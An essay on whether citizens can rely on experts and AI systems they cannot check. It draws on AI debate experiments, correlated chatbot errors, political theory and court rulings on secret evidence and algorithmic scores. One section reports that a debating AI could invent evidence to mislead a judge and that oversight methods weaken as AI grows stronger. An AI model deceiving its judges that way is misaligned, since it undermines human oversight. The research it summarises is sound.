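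The debaters in these experiments are copies of the same model, so neither has better credentials or a longer track record than the other. The experiments therefore test only whether people can judge arguments. They can't show how well people would use the rest of Goldman's evidence, or whether people would judge two human experts the same way.

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates between people didn't help judges answer hard reading questions. Khan, Hughes and colleagues got much better results with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Their human judges answered questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI systems could read, and were right 60 per cent of the time without help, 78 per cent with a lone adviser and 88 per cent after a debate. The researchers had trained 30 judges and kept the 21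 who did best on agreement with one another and quality of explanation, so these weren't typical members of the public. Judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters.

The debaters could quote from the story, and software also helped the judges by marking each quotation that matched the text. Khan and colleagues expect that without this, the debater with the wrong answer could have invented another story, and the judge would have had no way to find out.

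Later experiments tested people who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether factual claims were true. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments, with 507 people in total, about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

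| Experiment | Correct before or without advice | Correct with a lone adviser | Correct after a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 61% (adviser group), 63% (debate group) | 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | 51% (adviser group), 41% (debate group) | 49% | 58% |

People with only one adviser often follow bad advice. In Rahman's experiment, when an adviser wrongly contradicted someone who had been right, that person switched to the wrong answer about half the time. People switched 75 per cent of the time when the adviser was right and they were wrong, so they had some ability to tell good advice from bad. But people are easiest to mislead when they hear from a single confident expert, as a claimant would if a benefits office provided only one.

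Debate did better in all three experiments, but in the newest one judges were right only 58 per cent of the time, a little better than a coin toss. Carro's debate group happened to start ten points below the adviser group, so its 16-point gain exaggerates the advantage of debate. The two groups finished about 9 points apart. The researchers wrote the test statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them. When they asked people about a related question instead of the one debated, the result was no longer clearly better than chance.

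Judges in Carro's experiments could tell, to some extent, when they were likely to be right. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, they were right 61 per cent of the time after the debate, but 74 per cent of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Combining several judges' votes helped only a little. Groups were right 62.5 per cent of the time after a debate, or 65 per cent if the votes of more confident judges counted for more. Discussing the debate with one another afterwards did not improve their accuracy. A panel of laypeople who hear both statisticians and then vote may therefore do only slightly better than the claimant alone, and would still make many mistakes.

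It is unclear whether debate will keep working as AI systems improve. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made AI judges more accurate, while more persuasive lone advisers made them less accurate. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a comparison of four oversight methods by Joshua Engels and colleagues. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

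### Asking several AI systems

The claimant could give both audit reports to several chatbots and go with the majority. This would be a cheap way to get many opinions, but they are unlikely to be independent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by three AI models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among human forecasters. Forecasting errors aren't the same as missed defects, but if two checkers each missed 20 per cent of defects and their misses were as closely correlated, both would miss the same defect about 16 per cent of the time, so the second would add very little to the first.

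The results are similar for legal questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average, often because one wrong option looked attractive. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority vote was often wrong even when a model had the right answer.

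Asking chatbots from different companies may not give the claimant independent opinions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer on over 99 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more closely correlated errors, so choosing better models won't necessarily make the opinions more independent.

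AI systems are also unreliable judges of debates. In Carro's experiments, hearing a debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent but cut that of a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72 to 48 per cent. The researchers also had panels of seven AI judges discuss their answers, after instructing some of them to start from false beliefs. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in a correct minority gave up the right answer 16.5 per cent of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority corrected themselves only 8.6 per cent of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 per cent. Diversity seems to have helped, but these panels also had varied personas, so the mix of models may not explain all of the improvement.

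### An assistant that checks for her

An AI assistant could still help the claimant inspect her own case. It might tell her that one payroll return in her file comes from a town where she has never worked, and show her the page. She could then recognise the mistake herself. Even if she later learned that the assistant was often wrong, she would still have good reason to object, because she had seen the evidence.

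If the assistant tells her only that the audit office's statistician is more convincing, she has delegated the judgement again, this time to the assistant. Her belief would lose its support if she found out that the assistant was unreliable. She therefore has to ask the same questions about the assistant as she did about the statisticians, including who pays for it, how good its record is and whether it runs on the same model as the software that flagged her. She still has to do this if the assistant explains its answer in simple words but she can't check the explanation.

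Most real assistants would do some of both. Even an assistant that shows her only documents she can read chooses which ones to show, and she won't know about the bank record it overlooked. She can reduce the risk by asking one assistant to argue the office's case and another to argue hers, each citing pages in the file. Khan's experiment lends this approach some support, since judges did best when they had opposing arguments and quotations verified by software. But there may be no page that lets her settle the question of how the audit office's sample was weighted, and she will have to rely on someone for that.

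The assistant does have one advantage over the audit office as a delegate. She chose the assistant and can stop using it if it misleads her, but she can't dismiss the audit office. If the audit office approves the software, the benefits office will keep acting on the software's flags whether or not she trusts the auditors.

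## Does relying on experts leave citizens in charge?

When the audit office approves the benefits software, its judgement binds the claimant even if she thinks the auditors are wrong. Their record and their answers to objections may give her some idea of whether they are right. But being right doesn't settle whether their judgement may bind people who can't assess it, just as a doctor who is right that her patient should stop drinking has no authority to lock up his wine.

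Daniel Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* uses "epistocracy" to mean a regime in which those who know best rule. Few people openly want one, but a public body can move towards one by buying software. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, imagine a company whose chief executive thinks more sensitively about society than anyone in government. She has sounder principles built into the software than the administration asked for, and the administration doesn't understand the software well enough to notice. The community benefits, but they call this a benign form of technocracy, not self-government, because someone who doesn't answer to the public is shaping public decisions. Anyone troubled by the example must think that the state owes its citizens more than good results.

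### When is deference blind?

In *Democracy without Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) criticises several proposals that would bypass citizens to get better decisions. One is the "expertocratic shortcut", under which ordinary citizens blindly defer to experts. She thinks such deference is incompatible with self-government, because citizens govern themselves only if they can come to endorse the laws they live under as their own.

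She has no objection to delegation as such, so a lot depends on the word "blind". In a reply to her critics, *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), she separates three meanings. Deference is informationally blind if a citizen knows nothing about the subject. It is reflectively blind if she has no reason at all for choosing this authority over another. It is politically blind if she has no reason to expect that the authority will decide as she would have done herself, given the relevant information and her own interests, values and policy aims. Lafont's argument concerns only political blindness, and she applies it to a range of cases:

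| Delegation | Is it politically blind? |
|---|---|
| A voter picks a representative by tossing a coin | Yes |
| A voter picks a representative for his political programme | No |
| Experts set interest rates to meet priorities that citizens have chosen | No, even if the citizens know no economics |
| Judges apply laws that citizens' representatives have passed | No |
| Citizens obey a majority because it is the most likely to be correct | Yes |
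| Citizens authorise a dictator and may revoke the decision later | Yes |

The political theorist Robert Goodin suggested that citizens who value correctness above all could identify with majority decisions that are likely to be correct. Lafont replies that a citizen can make a decision her own only by fitting it in with her other beliefs, which she can't do without knowing the reasons for it. Suppose a majority votes to permit gene editing of human embryos. If the majority's reason is that gene editing is harmless, the decision commits her to different views on other questions than if the reason is that the benefits outweigh the risks.

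Lafont's argument is convincing for gene editing, but less so for whether a payroll return belongs to the claimant. The claimant only wants the right answer to that question, so evidence that an auditor is accurate is also evidence that he will conclude what she would have concluded with his information. The argument matters more when the auditors declare the software "acceptable", because they are then deciding how many false accusations are too many. Their skill gives the claimant no reason to expect that they will weigh those accusations as she would.

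The case of the dictator shows that a right to withdraw isn't enough for Lafont. This goes further than a passage in her book, quoted in the blog post *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (2024), where she writes that citizens are not deferring blindly to the extent that they keep some capacity for control. A citizen can have control without a reason to expect agreement, or a reason to expect agreement without control. If former shift workers ran the audit office, the claimant might expect them to see things her way, though she had no say over them. Or she might have a vote that helps remove the minister, but no idea what the auditors will do next. Lafont can allow for this, since she told Richard Marshall, in *The Crisis of Democracy*, that avoiding blind deference is only a minimal condition, which a system may meet without being democratic.

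### Can citizens choose the aims and leave the means to experts?

The philosopher Thomas Christiano deals with citizens' ignorance by dividing the labour. Citizens define society's aims, while legislators devise the means and put them into law, he wrote in 2008, in a passage that a critic quotes in the blog post *values only voting* (2017). In a 2012 essay, Christiano extended this scheme to experts, who advise on the means while citizens keep control of the aims.

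Lafont similarly writes in *A militant defence of democracy* (2020) that doctors and economists can explain the choices a pandemic forces on a country, but citizens must decide which economic risks are worth taking to save lives. Likewise, the claimant can say without knowing any statistics that the benefits office should recover money from people who hide their earnings but should not ruin honest people.

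But that aim doesn't tell the office's statisticians where to draw the line between an ordinary discrepancy and a false declaration. Suppose the office handles 10,000 files and 500 of the claimants are hiding earnings. The figures below are invented, but any such line has similar effects.

| Discrepancy that counts as false | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | Honest people accused |
|---|---|---|---|
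| More than 5 per cent | 450 | 50 | 950 |
| More than 10 per cent | 350 | 150 | 285 |
| More than 20 per cent | 250 | 250 | 95 |

A statistician might recommend the 20 per cent line because it produces the fewest mistakes, at 345, compared with 435 at 10 per cent and 1,000 at 5 per cent. Choosing this way treats a missed fraud and a false accusation as equally bad. An accountant might recommend the cheapest line. If each missed fraud costs the office 3,000 euros and each false accusation costs it 300 euros in staff time, that is the 5 per cent line, at 435,000 euros. This total excludes the harm to a falsely accused person who can't pay her rent.

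The choice between them comes down to one number. Let k be the number of missed frauds that are as bad as one false accusation, and let p be the chance that a particular person is hiding earnings. If the office accuses her, the expected harm is (1 − p)k, because she may be honest. If it doesn't, the expected harm is p, because she may not be. So it should accuse her only if p > (1 − p)k, which is the same as

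p > k / (1 + k)

The statistician's k is 1, so he would accuse anyone more likely than not to be guilty. The accountant's k is 0.1, so he would accuse anyone with a chance of guilt above about 9 per cent. The 5 per cent line flags 765 people whom the 10 per cent line does not, and 100 of them, or 13 per cent, are hiding earnings. If the office knew nothing more about these 765 people, the accountant would accuse all of them and the statistician none.

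The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. A citizen who agrees has a k of 10 and would want a chance of guilt above 91 per cent. Even among the people over the 20 per cent line, only 250 out of 345, or 72 per cent, are hiding anything. That citizen would therefore reject all three lines and let the office treat a discrepancy only as a reason to investigate further.

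The office can use payroll data to help estimate p, but not to decide what k should be. The division of labour can still work if the statisticians draw up the table and elected representatives choose the line. A member of parliament doesn't need to know how the statisticians estimated the figures to see that lowering the line from 10 to 5 per cent would mean catching 100 more frauds and accusing 665 more honest people.

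Whoever draws up the table can still steer the choice. If it has no column for people who lose their homes, or doesn't separate shift workers from salaried staff, parliament may never discuss those groups. *The expertocratic shortcut*, a critique of Lafont, argues that scientific experts can be ignorant of citizens' concerns and may expect politicians to accept the experts' agenda. Citizens also may not know how they rank two aims until they see how much of one they must give up for the other, so they can't settle the aims once and leave the rest to experts.

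Christiano's essay suggests that people with overlapping knowledge can partly remedy this by connecting experts to voters. A parliamentary researcher may know enough statistics to question the auditors and enough politics to explain the answer to a committee. A claimants' adviser who has seen evictions could tell that researcher which column is missing from the data.

### Is it enough that someone can object?

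In *Critical Elitism* (2017), the political theorist Alfred Moore argues that citizens can reasonably defer to experts they can't assess if the experts' claims remain open to public challenge. A citizen doesn't have to make the challenge herself. If critics have the information and opportunity to object, and the experts would have to answer them, the absence of serious objections gives her some reason to trust the experts. She can't infer anything from a lack of objections if nobody is allowed to object.

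Amsterdam's parking controls illustrate how this can work. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes how camera cars patrol the city while software checks the licence plates of parked cars against a national register. If a driver hasn't paid within five minutes of the scan, a human reviewer looks at four photographs and, if in doubt, sends someone by scooter. Drivers have six weeks to appeal against a fine. They can see the photographs on a website, and another service will object on their behalf free of charge. Most drivers will never study how the software reads plates, but a driver fined for someone else's car can see the mistake and has an easy way to correct it.

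The appeal covers only the fine, not what the city may use the cameras for. Amsterdam also uses the cars to find stolen vehicles, and has explored using them to help with advertising taxes and rubbish collection. A resident who objects to these uses needs another channel. Alfrink and colleagues made a video of an imaginary camera car that was more open to dispute, and used it in interviews with 17 of the city's civil servants who work with AI. They conclude that civic participation has representation problems, that public AI systems should fit existing democratic practices, and that cities need more capacity to develop and run such systems responsibly. These are the views of officials in one city, and drivers and residents might have named other obstacles.

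Representation is a serious problem for Moore's view, because people who are ill, busy or afraid may stay silent about a bad decision, as some of the insurance patients may have done. Silence is better evidence when the office also looks for objections, for example by phoning a sample of people who didn't appeal.

Cathrine Holst and Anders Molander, in *Public Deliberation and the Fact of Expertise* (2017), put more of the burden on the experts. They accept that modern democracies need experts and that laypeople often can't judge them directly, so they look for institutions that make experts accountable. Some of their mechanisms, such as sanctions for misconduct, deal with how experts behave. Others improve the conditions in which experts form judgements, for example by mixing disciplines on a committee so that its members don't all overlook the same thing. They also want experts to defend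 their conclusions to other experts, to officials and politicians, and to the wider public.

This goes a long way towards making the auditors careful and honest, but it doesn't give them the right to choose k. Even if an auditor explains the 20 per cent line candidly to every audience and answers all their questions, she is still defending her own preference unless parliament has chosen how to weigh missed fraud against false accusations.

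### Who is owed the explanation?

Suppose the office tells the claimant which payroll return caused the software's error, apologises and pays her. It has explained its decision to the person affected, but other citizens still don't know what rule the software follows, who approved it, or whether the office applies it to everyone.

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024), Seth Lazar argues that a public office owes citizens an explanation of how it uses its power. On his view, reasonably competent members of the political community must be able to determine that those who hold power over them use it legitimately and with proper authority. They can't determine this if officials can't explain the software they rely on. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) reads Lazar as making explanation a condition of legitimate power rather than a convenience for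 users.

An office has to explain itself separately to the community and to the claimant, because they need different information. The community needs to know the rule, who had the authority to adopt it, and how often it goes wrong and for whom, but it doesn't need to see the claimant's bank statements. The claimant needs the records in her own file, which a report on the whole system won't contain.

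Lazar's standard doesn't require every citizen to study the software, so specialists can do some of the checking. But a confidential audit would not meet the standard. If the auditors may publish only the word "approved", even a competent citizen can't tell whether they examined the right things.

Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean that people subject to a power believe its holders exercise it rightfully. He suggests that an operator who can't explain each decision publish stable principles stating what the system tries to do and what it won't do, send short letters giving reasons for significant decisions, and offer a predictable way to get a second look. These measures are sensible, but people may accept a power that they would reject if they knew more about it, so a survey showing that most claimants trust the office wouldn't answer Lazar.

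Loi and Spielkamp ask whether auditors can receive the explanation on the public's behalf. They think that this can be a real form of public accountability, and distinguish it from the direct form:

- In direct accountability, the public itself controls the administration, which has to make information available to everyone.
- In indirect accountability, auditors have a right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers. The public acts through its legislators, who give the auditors this right, and through the courts, which can impose sanctions if the administration refuses to answer or fails to meet the rules.

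The indirect form has demanding conditions, since the auditors' right must have a basis in law and the auditors must themselves be accountable to the public, with clear liabilities if they fail. Loi and Spielkamp take the model from financial auditing, and concede in a footnote that such systems often fail, "sometimes spectacularly". They also consider private companies that hire auditors by contract, where the main sanction is that customers may avoid a firm without a good audit. That sanction wouldn't help the claimant, because she can't take her benefits claim to a competing office.

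Loi and Spielkamp then examined official guidance to see whether it makes these distinctions. From an inventory of 172 sets of AI guidelines, they selected the 16 most directly connected to the public sector, and one researcher classified what each recommends. The guidelines clearly called for identifying who is responsible for a system, and many also asked for records, tests, risk assessments or ways to contest decisions. But Loi and Spielkamp found little awareness that direct and indirect accountability depend on different rights. The guidelines often didn't explain why accountability matters or what it requires. Where they called for something like an audit, they didn't make clear what auditors could demand or what they would be liable for.

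Ordinary safety and quality controls get a lot of attention in the guidelines, often under the heading of accountability. Loi and Spielkamp suggest this may be because the idea of auditing influenced the guidelines. They regard such controls as good practice, but not as accountability unless someone also has a right to information and there is a way to impose sanctions. Their study covers guidelines available by 2021 and relies on one person's classification of them. It can't show what public bodies did, since an office may do more or less than its guidelines recommend.

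### Could a panel of citizens do the checking?

Citizens could also delegate to other citizens. Mark Warren and John Gastil argued in 2015 that a panel of randomly selected people can be a trustworthy guide for voters who don't have time to study an issue. The members hear the evidence at length, and unlike party politicians or campaigners, they have no career that depends on the answer. A voter who can't tell which of two experts is biased may therefore have good reason to listen to the panel.

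Oregon has tried this in its Citizens' Initiative Review. A panel of about two dozen voters, chosen to resemble the electorate, spends several days questioning campaigners and experts about a ballot measure. The panel then writes a short statement, which the state prints in its official voters' pamphlet.

In 2010, voters went against the recommendations of two panels. One panel voted 21 to 3 against longer mandatory sentences for certain repeat sex offenders and drunk drivers, but about 57 per cent of voters approved the measure. Another panel supported medical marijuana dispensaries by 13 to 11, but about 56 per cent of voters rejected them. However, when Gastil and colleagues showed some voters the sentencing panel's statement in an online experiment, reading it improved their knowledge of the measure and made them less likely to support the change. The panel seems to have influenced people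 who read its statement, but many voters probably never read it.

Lafont welcomes panels that inform public debate, but objects when people vote as a panel recommends without looking at its reasons. A panel that represents the public also reflects its disagreements, so she thinks citizens have no more reason to assume that the panel's majority shares their values than that its minority does. Her claim seems too strong. If 21 of 24 people who resemble the electorate reach the same conclusion, a voter who knows nothing unusual about herself has some reason to think she would have reached it too. But she has hardly any reason to think so if the vote is 13 to 11, and a shift worker may know that her interests differ from those of most panel members.

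Lafont also worries about how blind votes affect other citizens. She imagines a recommendation that wins 80 per cent of the vote instead of 65 per cent because passive citizens followed the panel. If the other voters split 65 to 35, about 43 per cent of voters would have to be passive to produce this result. Campaigners against the proposal would then face what looks like overwhelming public support, although nearly half the voters had formed no opinion of their own.

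She objects more strongly to letting panels make binding decisions. The members represent only themselves and may change their minds completely during the discussions, while the rest of the public hears none of the evidence. Christiano (2020), in *The Possibility of Democratic Participation*, thinks her arguments against rule by such panels are good, but not enough to show why we should reject it. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* proposes that citizens nominate candidates for a lottery, in which those with more nominations are more likely to be drawn. This would give people some influence over who decides, though they would still not hear the evidence.

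For the benefits software, a panel would be better suited to choosing k than to deciding which statistician has weighted a sample correctly. Its members could hear from people who had lost their payments and from officials who investigate fraud, then recommend a value and publish both sides' reasons. Parliament would still make the decision, and voters could hold it responsible.

### What if people lose the skills to object?

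All these arrangements need people who can recognise a bad argument or a bad decision. Avigail Ferdman, in *AI deskilling is a structural problem* (2025), argues that AI can create conditions in which people no longer develop and exercise important human capacities. Telling individuals to think for themselves doesn't help much if their work and the people around them give them little occasion to do so.

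Some evidence from medicine suggests that skills can fade in this way. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. Doctors found such growths in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they carried out without AI afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

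A caseworker who has approved the software's flags for five years may forget how to read a payroll return. The office could still have an appeals desk, but nobody there could tell when the software was wrong. The next generation of auditors would have learned the work from people who relied on the software. This is a particular problem for Moore, because an absence of objections means little if people have lost the ability to object.

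Institutions can keep people from losing skills by requiring them to use those skills. The office could have caseworkers decide one file in twenty before they see the software's result, then compare the two. This would keep them in practice and reveal errors in the software. New auditors could start by investigating complaints by hand. Most claimants could never audit payroll software, so they have no such skill to lose. An assistant that shows them the relevant page of their file may enable them to object for the first time.

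This answers the claim that relying on AI must destroy the skills people need to contest it. But it depends on offices paying for work that looks like duplication. If the software saves money by reducing the number of caseworkers, offices will also be under pressure to cut this work on one file in twenty.

### What citizens can't hand over

Suppose parliament proposes to let the audit office set the threshold for false declarations and approve the software, and nobody could challenge its decisions afterwards. All of these writers would have grounds to object, but they would ask for different changes.

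Lafont would want public debate to set the priorities behind the line, and would insist that citizens keep an effective legal right to contest the rule. Christiano could leave more to the auditors once citizens, through their representatives, had decided how to weigh missed fraud against false accusations. Moore might even let the auditors propose the line, provided that outsiders could challenge it in public and the auditors had to reply. Holst and Molander would require the auditors to defend the line to audiences outside their profession.

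Lazar would require the office to publish enough for competent citizens to judge whether it uses its power properly. Loi and Spielkamp could accept confidential inspection of some material, but only by auditors whose rights and liabilities are set by a law that citizens can change through their legislature. Warren and Gastil would let a panel advise voters, who could ignore its advice, as they could in Oregon. Ferdman's argument implies that citizens must also judge such matters often enough to remain able to use whatever powers they retain.

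The main disagreement is over who should choose k. Moore comes closest to letting experts choose it, subject to challenge, while Lafont and Christiano reserve the choice for citizens. Lafont and Christiano have the better case, since it is a choice about values, like the one COMPAS's developers faced. But even if parliament chooses k well, 285 honest people will still be accused under the 10 per cent line. If the claimant is one of them, she will need someone at the office to look at her sister's bank transfer.

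## What have courts required when people cannot inspect everything?

An official who agrees to look at the sister's transfer may still refuse to show the claimant the rest of her file. The office might cite the vendor's trade secrets, another person's privacy or an informant's safety, and any of these may be a good reason. Judges have ruled on similar refusals in cases about voting machines, terrorism suspects, credit scores and teachers' jobs. They applied different laws, so their rulings don't settle what a benefits office owes a claimant. But they all had to decide what someone else may inspect on a person's behalf and what that person must be able to see directly.

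### Votes that nobody could recount

In Germany's 2005 parliamentary election, about two million people voted on computers made by Nedap. The machines stored the votes only in electronic memory, counted them, and displayed or printed the totals. Two citizens objected, and in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 March 2009*, the Federal Constitutional Court held that the machines violated the constitution because citizens must be able to check the essential steps of an election reliably and without expert knowledge.

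Experts had already inspected the machines. Germany's national metrology institute had examined samples, the interior ministry had approved the models, and the manufacturer or the local authority had to check each machine before the election. The ministry refused to publish the test reports, citing Nedap's company secrets.

The court held that official testing couldn't replace a check by citizens. The tests took place long before the vote, and only specialists could evaluate them. For the same reason, the court thought publishing the reports, or even the source code, wouldn't help much. It also noted that a fault in one program can affect every machine that runs it, whereas large-scale fraud with paper ballots takes a lot of effort and is likely to be discovered.

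Suppose 600 people vote at a polling station, 310 for one party and 290 for another, and faulty software in the voting machine switches 20 votes from the first party to the second. The machine reports 290 and 310. Officials who compare the total with the number of voters will find that both are 600, and if they read the machine's memory again, they will get the same wrong result.

The court did not ban voting computers or require voters to understand them. For example, a machine could print each vote on a slip of paper for the voter to check before it goes into a box. Anyone who can read and count could then find the 20 switched votes without knowing anything about the software. But this works only if voters read their slips and someone counts enough of them.

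The court treated elections as special because they are the first link in the chain through which citizens give officials their power. It held that voters must be able to satisfy themselves that the result is right, and that the state's own duty to run elections properly isn't enough. There is good reason not to leave this check to accountable experts, because if only officials can check the count, the people they answer to may have been put in office by a false one.

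The claimant knows something is wrong when her payments stop, but with a secret ballot, a voter whose machine records her vote for the wrong party never finds out, so she has no reason to complain.

The court allowed exceptions that serve other constitutional aims, such as postal voting, which lets more people take part. It didn't accept faster results or fewer spoilt ballots as reasons to give up public checking. Switzerland, which offers online voting to some citizens, relies much more on specialists.

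The German court let the 2005 election result stand because it saw no sign that the machines had miscounted and wanted to protect the elected parliament. The remedy was sensible, but the lack of signs proved little, because the machines kept no independent record that could have revealed a miscount.

### A lawyer who has seen the secret file

In Britain, the Prevention of Terrorism Act 2005 allowed the home secretary to restrict a person's movements on reasonable suspicion of involvement in terrorism. The strictest of these "control orders" came close to house arrest. A judge reviewed each order, but the government could rely on closed material, which the suspect and his own lawyers never saw. A special advocate, a lawyer with security clearance, read this material and argued on the suspect's behalf. Once she had read it, she needed the court's permission to speak to him.

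Few people get a delegate as dedicated as the special advocate, who works only for the suspect's interests and can question witnesses before an independent judge. One judge found that the essence of the case against a man known as AF was in the closed material, and that AF didn't know what it was. The judge still thought the advocates had given AF enough protection.

In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009), AF and two other men took their cases to the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court. The special advocates told the court about the limits of their role. They could test whether the evidence was reliable and consistent, suggest innocent interpretations, and argue that the case against the suspect was weak overall. But without the suspect's help, they couldn't supply contradicting evidence or an explanation they hadn't thought of themselves.

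Suppose an informant says that a suspect gave a courier 2,000 pounds on 12 March. The advocate can show that the informant has lied before, or that another report puts the courier elsewhere that day. But if the suspect was paying for a used car, the advocate can't know this, and the suspect can't tell her because he doesn't know that the payment matters. An auditor who never spoke to the claimant could miss her sister's loan in the same way.

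Shortly before the Lords began hearing the appeals, the European Court of Human Rights had ruled on eleven people whom Britain had detained as suspected international terrorists. In *Case of A. and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2009), it accepted that special advocates could partly make up for secrecy, but only if the detainee knew enough to instruct them. The answer depended on what he had been able to see:

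| What the detainee knows | Can he challenge the case effectively? |
|---|---|
| Most of the evidence, including the part that matters most | Yes |
| Little or none of the evidence, but specific allegations | He should be able to |
| Only general assertions, while the decision rests solely or decisively on secret evidence | No |

If the government says that a man attended a training camp at a stated place between stated dates, he can show that he was elsewhere without learning who reported him. He can't do this if it says only that he has links to terrorists.

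The Lords applied this test and allowed all three appeals. The government could keep its sources and the details of its evidence secret, but it had to tell each man enough about the allegations for him to instruct his advocate, however strong the secret evidence was. Baroness Hale had explained in an earlier case that the government could still refuse to disclose material, but it then couldn't rely on that material, and the court might not uphold the order. She added that authorities under pressure often find they can disclose more than they first thought.

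Lord Hoffmann thought the rule was too rigid and agreed only because the European ruling bound the United Kingdom. In his view, evidence that looks irrefutable to an experienced tribunal usually is, so disclosing it would seldom change the result. He also objected to letting dangerous people go free because of a small chance that they could have answered the evidence. Blackstone's ratio was ten guilty men freed to spare one innocent man, and Lord Hoffmann doubted that a system which freed a thousand would protect the public.

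Lord Phillips partly agreed. He noted that reasonable suspicion is a low threshold, and thought judges could sometimes be sure that no explanation would dispel it. But suspicion can also rest on misread facts that the suspect could easily explain. He didn't want to rely on judges to tell these cases apart, and he thought people who never learn the case against them will understandably resent the result.

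Lord Hoffmann is right that disclosure has drawbacks. Lawyers know that people rarely refute strong evidence, but they know this mainly from cases in which the accused could see the evidence and reply. In a secret hearing the accused doesn't get that chance, so we can't tell much about how strong the evidence is from the fact that nobody refutes it.

The minimum also depends on what is at stake. Lord Phillips limited his conclusion to people who face consequences at least as severe as those of a control order. In 2011, in *Home Office v Tariq*, the UK Supreme Court refused to extend the same guarantee to an immigration officer who had lost his security clearance and alleged discrimination. So the benefits claimant couldn't assume a British court would give her the guarantee AF got. But a delegate who couldn't speak to her would face the same difficulty as AF's advocates.

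### Explaining a secret score

A woman called CK in court papers wanted a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month. The phone company refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found she wasn't creditworthy. The agency told her it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic data, and sent her a score that made her look like a very good customer. It claimed that a trade secret allowed it to withhold anything more.

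European data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in decisions based solely on automated processing. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that this gives people a right to an explanation. The credit agency must tell the claimant, in terms she can understand, which of her data it used and how it used them to reach the result. The court reasoned that the same law lets people contest such decisions, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for them.

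The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. Giving her a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough.

Suppose an agency averages three factors with equal weight and requires a score of at least 65. An applicant gets 90 for payment history, 80 for age and 10 for her address, so her score is 60. Telling her that the factors have equal weight would be true but useless. If the other two stay the same, the address score x that she needs is given by

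(90 + 80 + x) / 3 ≥ 65, so x ≥ 25

If the agency tells her that she would have passed if her address had scored 25, she knows what to dispute. She may reply that she has moved, or that where she lives shouldn't count. The agency doesn't have to reveal how it scores every street in Vienna.

The Court of Justice also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to withhold such information, or information about other people, must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. This is a sensible use of delegated inspection because it protects real secrets without letting the company decide what counts as a secret.

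It's less clear who checks whether the explanation is true. The Vienna court that referred the case had reason to worry, because the good score CK had received didn't match the refusal. Its expert wanted her to get the formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's account. The Court of Justice didn't make that list a general requirement, though it did say that the agency must explain how it reached the actual result. But an authority can weigh secrecy against access without running the software. A false explanation can also be short and easy to understand, so someone with access to the secret material should recalculate the score.

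This right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so the benefits office might argue that its caseworker made the decision. That argument would be weak if the caseworker routinely accepted the software's flags. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on that score. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also gives people a right to an explanation of the part an AI system played in certain high-risk decisions. The Act's right covers decisions that a person makes using the system's output, including some about public benefits.

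### When the employer can't check the score either

Houston's school district used secret scores to decide which teachers to keep. From 2011 to 2015, it rated many of them partly with EVAAS, software from the company SAS that compares the growth in their students' test results with the state average. SAS divided each teacher's result by its standard error, a measure of how uncertain the result is:

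Teacher Gain Index = EVAAS score / standard error

An index below −2 put a teacher in the lowest group. If two teachers' students both fell 4 points short of the average, and the teachers' standard errors were 1.99 and 2.01, their indices would be −2.01 and −1.99. Only the first teacher would be in the lowest group, even though there is no meaningful difference between them. The district aimed to retain no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

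The teachers' union and several teachers sued. SAS wouldn't show its algorithms to the teachers or to the district, which admitted that it didn't check the scores or pay anyone else to do so. The teachers' expert received far more access to the code than a teacher would get, but still couldn't reproduce the scores. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) that teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were correct.

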